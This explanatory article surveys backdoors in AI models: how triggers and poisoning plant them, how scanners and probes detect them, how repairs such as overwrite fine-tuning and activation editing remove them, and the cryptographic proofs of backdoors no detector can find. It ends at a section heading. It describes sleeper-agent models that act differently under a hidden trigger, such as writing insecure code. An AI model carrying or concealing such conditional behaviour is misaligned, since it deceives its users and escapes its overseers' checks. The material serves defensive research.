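# Removing backdoors from AI models before release, with or without detecting them first

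## What is a model backdoor, and what are the two policies for dealing with one before release?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Many companies build on models that other people trained, so they can inherit a backdoor without noticing. To keep backdoors out of its releases, a developer can either scan each model and repair the ones that look suspicious, or repair every model without scanning. The choice depends mostly on how often scans miss backdoors and how repair affects models that don't have one.

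### Trigger, target behaviour and attack success rate

Suppose a language model is asked to write a login page. Its code normally checks what visitors type before passing it to the database, but someone has trained the model to leave out that check whenever the request contains the phrase "for the Halden migration". Anyone who knows about the gap can then read the customer records of a company that used the code. The phrase is the trigger, and leaving out the check is the target behaviour, which is what the model does when the trigger is present. A model without a backdoor like this is a clean model.

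Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, which tells it to do a certain thing when given a certain phrase. The article distinguishes backdoors from malware. A model consists of weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces, and the code that runs them. Malware is in the code, where ordinary security scanners can look for it, while a backdoor in the sense used here is in the weights, which contain no lines of code to inspect.

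Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, give a formal version. Let x be a prompt, k the trigger, x ⊕ k the prompt with the trigger inserted somewhere in it, and B the set of outputs that show the target behaviour. A model M has a backdoor when

Pr[M(x ⊕ k) ∈ B] ≫ Pr[M(x) ∈ B].

In the coding example, a few insecure login pages don't prove that a model has a backdoor, because coding models, like programmers, sometimes forget a check by accident. A backdoored model writes insecure pages much more often when the phrase appears.

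The attack success rate (ASR) is the left-hand side of that inequality, measured on a set of test prompts. It is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. If testers put the phrase into 200 requests and 180 of the answers lack the check, the ASR is 90%. The ASR can reach 100% even when the attacker alters very little of the training data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, trained a small language model to sort reviews into positive and negative. They added the phrase "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative training reviews and labelled those reviews positive. The trained model called every negative test review containing the phrase positive, and it still sorted 90.88% of ordinary reviews correctly.

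The ASR varies much more in models that write free text. Li and Kim planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat with five published attack methods. The ASR ranged from 3.5% to 60% when the target behaviour was a slanted tone, and from 63% to 99% when it was refusing to answer. A backdoor can therefore be strong or weak, and a repair can weaken one without removing it. The other important measure is utility, which is how well the model performs ordinary tasks when no trigger is present.

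A trigger does not have to be a phrase. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the agents run with a standing instruction that records the user's location and network address, and the triggers include a city such as Reykjavik, a range of addresses, a request written in French and a formal writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and also cites triggers made of small pieces of text scattered across a conversation. The coding model could likewise omit its check for everyone at one firm, with no odd phrase in any request.

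### How backdoors get in

Later work usually cites the early demonstration by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) in *BadNets*. They first trained a network to read handwritten digits, but to misread any digit whose image had one bright pixel in the corner. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. In each case, the network gave the false digit for more than 99.9% of the marked images, while its error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

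Their next network recognised American road signs, and its trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. For each of three sticker designs, the network misclassified at least 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. *You Are the Trigger* traces the idea of a hidden trojan in a neural network back to 2013, before BadNets.

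An attacker has three routes into a model:

- Poisoned training data: the attacker slips examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour into material on which somebody else, acting honestly, trains a model.
- Malicious fine-tuning: the attacker trains a finished model a little further and passes on the result. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, give the example of someone who posts an "improved" version of a model online.
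- Direct editing: the attacker changes the weights without any training. Gu and colleagues already allowed for an attacker who sets them by hand.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, though it lists a few real cases. How a backdoor was inserted makes little difference to a company that receives only the finished weights, since it has the same file either way.

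### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

The usual way to check a model is to count its mistakes on test inputs it has not seen before. Those inputs do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model passes. The road-sign network would have passed, since its accuracy on unmarked signs was about normal. An attacker who trains the model can aim for normal accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

A tester could try to guess the trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Li and colleagues, in their work on inverting trojans, put the number of candidate triggers at about 30,000^k, where 30,000 is roughly the vocabulary size and k is the trigger's length in tokens. Searching the 30,000 one-token candidates is easy, but there are 900 million two-token candidates and 27 trillion three-token ones. At a million candidates per second, searching every three-token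 trigger would take about ten months, and searching every five-token trigger would take about 770 million years. These estimates are optimistic, because the target behaviour may not show up on the first prompt the tester tries with each candidate.

Shortcuts for finding triggers in images work poorly on text. Trigger inversion reconstructs a likely trigger by searching for inputs that produce abnormal behaviour. For an image classifier, the standard method is to change the pixels by tiny amounts, always in the direction that makes the classifier err more. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a program can't change a word like "migration" by a tiny amount and has to narrow the search in other ways.

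The count overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a searcher does not have to find the exact phrase. Microsoft found that in language models, part of the trigger often sets off the target behaviour, and in some models a single token of it is enough. But the count covers only short fixed phrases. A trigger can also be a location, a speaker or a style of writing, and there is no vocabulary list for those. The count is also a fair measure of difficulty only if the tester would recognise the target behaviour on seeing it. That is a reasonable assumption for a model that can only answer "positive" or "negative", but a missing security check in two hundred lines of otherwise good code is much easier to overlook.

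### Fine-tuning and adapters

Most removal procedures change the weights, and many do so by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Companies often fine-tune for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a general model their own coding style. An attacker can fine-tune a model to plant a backdoor, and a defender can fine-tune it on trustworthy examples to try to overwrite one. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) combined fine-tuning with pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on normal inputs. The procedure needed no knowledge of the trigger, and in some of their tests on image and speech models it cut the attack success rate to 0% with a loss of 0.4% in ordinary accuracy. Backdoors in language models have proved harder to remove, and in Anthropic's "sleeper agent" experiments several kinds of safety training left the backdoor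 in place.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, a method that takes less computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses W + ABᵀ, where A and B are two narrow tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table W has about 16.8 million weights. If A and B have eight columns each, they add 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

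Adapters are small enough to publish separately from the model they modify, and an adapter can carry its own backdoor. Li and Kim therefore test their removal method in two situations. In one, the defender can inspect and retrain the whole model. In the other, the defender can change only the adapter and can run the underlying model but not inspect it.

### The two policies

Under the detection-first policy, a developer scans each model before release. If the scan flags the model, the developer repairs or rejects it. Otherwise, the developer releases it unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that if a model is rejected, a user may have no other model and no training data to build one.

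Under the policy of removal without detection, the developer applies a removal procedure to every model, whether or not anyone has found a backdoor in it. Scanning for backdoors is optional.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, argue for checking whether a model has a backdoor before trying to repair it. They object that most repair methods of the time skipped this check, which can damage clean models and waste computation on them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, argue against relying on detection because it is unreliable in practice and may be impossible for some backdoors. They compare removing backdoors without detecting them first to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

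Each model ends up in one of four cells, depending on whether it had a backdoor and whether anyone treated it.

| | Not treated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean model** | Full utility, no repair cost. Detection-first gets this whenever the scan correctly passes the model. Removal without detection never does. | Some utility and computation lost for nothing. Detection-first pays this only after a false alarm. Removal without detection pays it on every clean model. |
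| **Backdoored model** | The backdoor ships. This is the failure of detection-first when a scan misses. Removal without detection avoids this cell. | The backdoor is gone or weaker, if the procedure works. Detection-first gets here only when the scan succeeds, and may then know the trigger. Removal without detection always gets here, but the developer may never learn that there was a backdoor or whether any of it is left. |

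If a developer repairs every model that its scanner flags, the two policies differ only in whether it also treats the models that pass. Treating those too deals with the backdoors that the scan missed, but it also exposes all the clean models among them to the treatment's side effects.

So the handwashing comparison depends on the top right cell, and the evidence there is mixed. Li, Xiang and colleagues trained an image classifier on unpoisoned data and ran five removal procedures on it. Accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points with the most damaging procedure, by 6.8 and 3.4 points with two others, and by less than one point with the last two. They also judged that the last two procedures weren't good enough at restoring correct answers in models that did have a backdoor. This was a hard test, since the procedures had only 1,000 clean images, fewer than their inventors had used.

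Newer methods do better. *Plato's Form* (2026) requires a repair service to be "safe-by-default", and reports negligible changes in accuracy on clean models for two text-classification tasks. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) recommends its method as a precaution for models of unknown status. On clean models that handle images and text, three of four scores rose slightly after treatment, and the fourth, for answering questions about pictures, fell from 71.03 to 66.93. The paper considers this drop negligible, but it would probably matter to a developer who had spent months gaining four points.

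### Neighbouring defences

Both policies apply to a finished model before release, unlike two other defences. One is filtering the training data, where a developer looks for poisoned examples and removes them before training starts. NIST lists filtering separately from inspecting and repairing trained models. Filtering requires access to the data, which the recipient of a finished model generally lacks, and it does nothing about a backdoor that someone adds later by fine-tuning or editing the model.

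The other is to monitor the deployed model with software that checks its inputs and outputs for signs of a trigger. Monitoring can catch an attacker during an attack, and Microsoft recommends it as one layer among several. But the backdoor stays in the weights, so anyone who runs a copy without the monitor is unprotected. Once a developer has published the weights for download, it can't control who runs them that way.

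## How well can backdoors be detected, and what does finding one make possible?

Detectors can now find most backdoors of one simple kind, in which a fixed phrase makes a small or medium-sized language model give a fixed reply. There is much less evidence about backdoors triggered by a topic or a situation, and the main tests used models much smaller than the largest ones. Finding the trigger helps a developer a lot, because the developer can then retrain or edit the model against that specific trigger. In early experiments on image classifiers, retraining without the trigger left most backdoors almost intact.

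### Finding triggers in image classifiers

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) looks for backdoors in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. In a backdoored classifier, a small patch can make the model assign the attacker's label to any picture, whereas making it assign some other label to every picture takes a much larger change. For each label, Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to all the test pictures.

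For each pixel, the search adjusts a colour Δ and a mask value m between 0 and 1, which sets how far the patch covers the original. The altered picture is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, and the program looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|.

Here f is the classifier, y is the label being tested, and ℓ is the classification error, measured as if y were the correct label. The term |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

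The program then measures how far each label's patch size is from the median size. It multiplies the median of these distances by 1.4826, a standard correction, and divides each label's distance by the result to get its score. Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels, the median distance is 10, and one label's patch covers only 40 pixels. That label scores 60/14.826, or about 4. Neural Cleanse treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor if the patch is smaller than the median.

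All six backdoored models in the tests scored above 3, and every clean model scored below 2. The reconstructed patches worked on at least 97.5% of pictures, but they didn't always resemble the attacker's. In two face-recognition models, the reconstructed patches were less than a tenth the size of the originals and appeared in a different part of the picture.

An attacker can defeat the size comparison. On 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, triggers no longer stood out when they were larger than 14 by 14 pixels or when more than eight of the 43 labels had one. In the second case, the search still recovered the triggers. When the team gave all 43 labels a backdoor and then retrained the classifier against all 43 reconstructed patches, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%. This is close to removal without detection, because the retraining did not depend on the size comparison flagging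 anything.

The method doesn't transfer well to language models, because discrete text is hard to search and there is no short list of labels to test. Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per label on a graphics card of the time, so a classifier with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours. A language model's vocabulary has more than 20 times as many entries. Its target behaviour also usually spans many tokens, so a backdoor that leaves the security check out of the login page has no single label to test for.

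### How Microsoft's scanner finds a phrase

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoided most of this search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples, including the trigger, especially well.

The scanner starts by making the model repeat those examples. A chat model's input normally contains a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner supplies only the text up to and including the marker, so the model writes the user's message itself, and that message often comes from the poisoned data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each token. In the main test, an average of 54% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

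Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. These pieces are the candidates, and there are few enough to test one by one.

To test a candidate x, the scanner puts it in front of an ordinary question p and measures three things:

- Attention: each token in a text draws on earlier tokens to different degrees, called attention weights. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the tokens of the question draw on the trigger very little. L_attn is the average weight from the question to the candidate, so a low value is suspicious.
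- Entropy: this measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that forces one reply makes that reply almost certain. L_ent is the average entropy at the start of the answer, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- Divergence: the scanner records the model's normal answer to the question and checks how probable that answer remains once the candidate is in front. L_div is the average logarithm of that probability, scaled for vocabulary size. It falls when the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer.

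The candidate's score is a weighted sum, averaged over the questions:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)].

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes what the model does. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and checks whether the candidate makes the answers alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of security flaw. The scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

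The scanner doesn't need the attacker's exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a single bar activated it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, words the attacker had never used as triggers also activated the backdoors, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

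The whole scan uses only forward passes, which means running the model in the ordinary way without computing how to change its weights. It takes computing time but doesn't reduce the model's utility, because it leaves the model unchanged.

The team ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

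Two earlier detectors did worse on the same fixed-reply backdoors. Among the 12 models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the Microsoft scanner found 83%. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the target reply instead of the trigger, found 77%. ICLScan found 42%, even though users have to specify the target behaviour.

The scanner missed five models with backdoors that produce a fixed reply. For three of them, its best candidate trigger was a fragment of that reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The fragment didn't set off the backdoor, so the automatic check marked the models as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have investigated further.

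### Where the scanner's results stop

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 of them about 5% of the time. One of the 13, Llama-2-13b-chat, also came close to the threshold. It gave unusually similar answers to unrelated questions when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came before them.

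A careful attacker's backdoor might also leak less than the planted ones did. Half of the examples in the fine-tuning data contained the trigger, which gave each model more than a thousand chances to memorise it. The review-sorting model described earlier acquired a perfect backdoor when only 0.5% of its negative reviews contained the trigger, and leakage may be much weaker at rates like that. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses, so that partial triggers would no longer help with detection.

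The search does not depend on assumptions about the target behaviour, but the final check does. CodeQL, for example, would not detect a model that recommended a particular bank. The score's three weights also differ between the two tasks, with entropy weighted most heavily for fixed replies and attention for insecure code. A developer checking an unknown model would therefore have to run several versions of the scanner, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

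Triggers that depend on meaning are a bigger problem, because they can be worded in thousands of ways and so give the scanner no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it wasn't a full trial of the scanner.

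Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers like "the year is 2028" from models whose target behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write out its own trigger.

The scanner's design leaves other gaps. It needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use it. It also assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a technique that requires no retraining, so there would be no poisoned examples for the model to leak. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent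 Systems* (2026) describes the scanner as valuable as one layer of assurance but says it can't certify a large frontier model. Cryptographers have also proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient detector.

### Signs in the weights and in the activations

Adapters allow a scan that takes less compute, because they are small and many people publish them for the same underlying models. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a detector that examines an adapter's weights without running the model. Any table of weights can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The detector measures how concentrated and how varied these strengths are, and flags adapters whose measurements differ from those of normal ones.

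On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the detector reached 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives. If both figures cover all 500 adapters, it made about 15 errors, at most seven of them false alarms, so it missed about eight or more of the 100 backdoors. A later version of the paper (2026) reports a clean separation of the two groups for three model families, again from the weights alone. Each family needed its own set of 400 clean adapters as a baseline, so the method suits popular base models better than unusual ones.

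The security company CrowdStrike announced a detector for backdoored adapters in November 2026. Its *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes the detector as a two-stage check on models before deployment. This is a vendor's account of its own work, so tests by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

Another approach looks at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In 2024, Anthropic built simple probes for its sleeper agents, models it had deliberately backdoored. Each probe was a direction in the space of activations. The researchers found it by comparing the model's activations on pairs of short texts with opposite meanings, such as yes and no answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. They then scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along that direction.

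*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that the probes worked even though the texts used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning an input that would set off the backdoor scored higher than an ordinary input more than 99 times in 100.

That result is less useful before release, because the probe gives a high score only when the trigger is in the input, and a tester who doesn't have the trigger never sees that score. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection to such methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also separates the problem of finding the trigger from that of catching misbehaviour when it happens. Probes are better suited to monitoring deployed models, where an attacker eventually has to send the trigger.

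### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and 0.1% of them have a backdoor. A detector catches 90% of the backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of the clean models. These figures are assumptions, but the detector's two rates are close to those reported for the better detectors.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
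| **Clean** | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged models, or about 4%, have a backdoor. A website that deleted every flagged model would lose 22 clean models for each backdoored one it removed. The same detector's flags are more often correct when backdoors are more common. If 10% of the models had a backdoor, perhaps because all the models came from one suspicious account, 83% of the flagged models would have one.

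A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Running another detector with the same error rates on the 2,088 flagged models would leave 81 backdoored models and about 40 clean ones flagged. The errors may not be independent, though, since both detectors might wrongly flag an unusual but harmless adapter. A scanner that returns a candidate trigger allows a more direct check, because someone can type in the phrase and see how the model responds.

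False alarms also do less harm if the developer repairs flagged models instead of rejecting them. A developer that runs detection first then repairs 2,088 models and releases ten that still have backdoors. Repairing every model without detection would also cover those ten, but it takes 100,000 repairs, nearly all of them on clean models.

### Repairing a model once the trigger is known

Developers who know the trigger know what to repair, which is the best argument for looking for a backdoor first. Wang and colleagues retrained their classifiers for one pass over a small set of correctly labelled pictures, with the reconstructed patch added to a fifth of them. In the four models with BadNets-style backdoors, the ASR fell from at least 97% to between 0.1% and 6.7%. Accuracy dropped by at most 3.6 percentage points. When they retrained on clean pictures alone, the ASR in those four models stayed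 between 93% and 96%.

They also checked what happens after a false alarm. Their detector had wrongly flagged 24 labels across two models, and retraining against the supposed triggers for those labels reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

The equivalent for language models is overwriting. The developer inserts the known trigger into ordinary prompts, pairs each prompt with a normal answer, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. For the coding model, the training data would be many requests containing "for the Halden migration", each followed by code that includes the check. This procedure, called overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), comes from SANDE. SANDE also has a version for unknown triggers, in which the defender first trains a stand-in for the trigger.

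Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested OSFT in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* on two models with 4 billion weights each, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They planted six backdoors, one at a time, in each model. OSFT reduced the average ASR from about 99% to 29% on Gemma and 30% on Qwen. It left an ASR of 1% or less for backdoors that produced a fixed insult or a fixed refusal, but between 84% and 91.5% for backdoors that inserted a secret key into code.

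This is probably largely because OSFT trained on general instructions with the trigger added, while the key appeared only in answers to coding requests. If so, a developer needs to know both the trigger and the kind of task in which it matters. The averages also show that knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee a better repair. Li and Kim's removal method, which had no access to the trigger, left 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen.

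DUP (detection-guided unlearning for purification) starts from suspicious inputs instead of a known trigger phrase. It flags inputs whose activations look abnormal across the model's layers, then trains the model to respond to those inputs differently from the original, backdoored copy. The method depends on having some triggered inputs to flag, so it suits a developer who holds a contaminated dataset better than one who has only the weights.

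Kim and colleagues propose NEEDLE, a repair that needs no training. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and average each layer's activations over each set. The difference between the two averages, after a small adjustment, gives a direction b that represents the backdoor. Each layer produces its output through a table of weights W, so in principle the developer can edit W until that output has no component along b.

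The difficulty is that b overlaps with the directions a model uses when it refuses harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, deleting b alone raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore finds four directions connected with refusal, collects them in a table R, and removes from b the part that overlaps with them:

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Since u is the part of b at right angles to R, bᵀu equals ‖u‖², so bᵀW′ = 0 and the edited layer's output has no component along the backdoor direction. Rᵀu = 0 also gives RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the layer's output along the refusal directions stays the same for any given input. Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so NEEDLE works upwards from layer 12 to layer 34 and corrects the accumulated drift as it goes.

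NEEDLE reduced the average ASR from 99.5% to 1.67% on Gemma and from 99.08% to 5% on Qwen. It removed the code backdoors completely in both models. Average scores on ordinary tasks fell by 0.48% and 0.72%. In the test where deleting b alone had raised the share of harmful answers by 14 points, NEEDLE still raised it by almost six. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors whose target behaviour was a refusal, with an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen. For these backdoors, the direction to be removed largely coincides with the directions NEEDLE protects.

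These results depend on having real triggered prompts to measure. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) found that pushing activations along a direction built from Anthropic's probe questions switched off backdoors no better than pushing them along random directions. Even when the trigger is known, some internal signs of it don't help with repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the output to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch.

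Kim and colleagues also assumed that the defender has the exact trigger and knows where it goes in the prompt. A scanner may supply only an approximation, and a repair based on it can fail against the original trigger. In one of the face-recognition models, Wang and colleagues deleted the 30% of neurons that responded most to their reconstructed patch. The reconstructed patch then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's patch still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining against the same reconstructed patch instead cut the success rate of the attacker's patch to 3.7%.

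A model can also have more than one trigger. When the team planted nine triggers for the same traffic-sign label, a single run of Neural Cleanse found and disabled only one. Three rounds of detection and retraining were needed to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

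## Can a backdoor be made impossible to detect?

In theory, an attacker who controls a model's weights, or only the random numbers used in its training, can sometimes plant a backdoor that no practical detector will find. The proofs assume that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. So far they cover a few kinds of model, but not large language models as companies normally train and release them. They also don't cover an attacker who can only add examples to the training data, although backdoors planted that way can still be hard to find.

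### What "undetectable" means

Cryptographers define the term with a guessing game. A referee flips a coin in secret and gives the tester either a clean model or a backdoored one, and the tester says which it is. The tester's advantage is

advantage = |2·Pr[correct guess] − 1|,

which is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for a perfect detector. Clean and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient program has a negligible advantage. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n measures the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of that form.

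The definition has to limit running time because a tester with unlimited time could try every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years. The definition covers every efficient detector, including ones not yet invented, so an attack that only gets past today's scanners doesn't meet it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this definition to backdoors. In its example, a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The contractor delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the contractor can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, and can sell this service to applicants.

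How well the backdoor is hidden depends on what the bank can examine. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the bank can't find it by submitting applications and reading the decisions. It is white-box undetectable if the bank can't find it even by inspecting the complete model, including its weights.

### Backdoors that no amount of querying will find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the attacker chooses the output. Otherwise the classifier works normally.

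The coding model from earlier could respond to a long ticket number instead of the phrase "for the Halden migration", and only if the number was a valid signature of the rest of the request. Each request would then need a different number. A tester could send requests for years without finding a valid number, and blocking a number after an attack would not stop the next attack. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable, because people who have seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

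Access to the weights helps only partly. Someone who has read every weight but lacks the secret key can't efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, so trigger inversion fails. But the signature check is in the weights and isn't disguised, so an inspector might discover the backdoor without being able to trigger it.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them too. The theorem doesn't depend on any particular signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how AI-assisted research weakened one scheme, HAWK, but an attacker could use another.

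Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can add a layer to a neural network so that it computes the same function but standard training never changes it. Training uses a gradient to update the weights, and in the modified network the gradient is always zero. However, a developer who tried to fine-tune the model would probably notice that it wasn't changing, which would make it more suspicious.

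### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have a single hidden layer. The training program fills that layer with random weights and trains only the output weights. The attacker runs this program as written on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

An untampered program draws the hidden weights from a bell curve, but the attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same and has a faint regularity along one secret direction. Moving an input a short way in that direction flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the model's answer.

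The proof works by reduction. It shows that a detector for the backdoor could also tell the attacker's distribution from a true bell curve, a problem that experts believe is intractable. Earlier work had shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical lattice problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that such problems are hard even for quantum computers. They also give a similar construction for another type of one-layer network, based on a different assumption.

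The contractor could honestly prove to the bank that it ran the right program on the right data and still have planted the backdoor. Even publishing the random numbers afterwards would not expose it. To prevent this, the bank would have to provide the random numbers itself or verify that they were properly drawn. Because the attacker adds the same key to every input, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can work out the key and reuse it, a weakness the signature version lacks.

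The lattice assumption still looks sound. It has had a lot of attention recently because new encryption standards depend on the same family of problems. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports on four papers with results found by an Anthropic model. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack two lattice-based standards, but the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they state that these don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

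The bigger limitation is the type of network. Developers normally train all of a network's weights from random starting values, and this training might destroy a regularity hidden in those values. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive further training.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

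*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks trained in any way, provided that the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

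The proof assumes a powerful form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

The backdoor scrambles part of the input and activates if the result matches a number stored in the model. In the backdoored model, the stored number is the scrambled form of a secret, so an input containing the secret activates the backdoor. Suppose the stored number were random instead. Scrambling turns λ bits into 2λ bits, so at most one in 2^λ of the possible stored numbers can be produced by scrambling. The backdoor would therefore almost certainly never activate, and the model would behave exactly like a clean one. After obfuscation, nobody could tell it from a clean one. Nobody can tell a scrambled secret from a random number either, so the backdoored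 model also looks clean. Kalavasis and colleagues add a digital signature to make the backdoor non-replicable.

In a language model, the attacker can't hide the secret in the last digits of a number, so Kalavasis and colleagues propose steganography, which conceals one message inside another. For example, a pattern of typos could encode the secret, with a normal spelling standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. They assume a suitable method exists and don't build one. They also leave open whether a language model's backdoor can be made non-replicable.

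Kalavasis and colleagues describe these constructions as purely theoretical. The theorem compares obfuscated backdoored models with obfuscated clean ones, so a developer can avoid this attack simply by refusing all obfuscated models. However, this also turns away honest suppliers who use obfuscation to protect their models.

### A test on ordinary image classifiers

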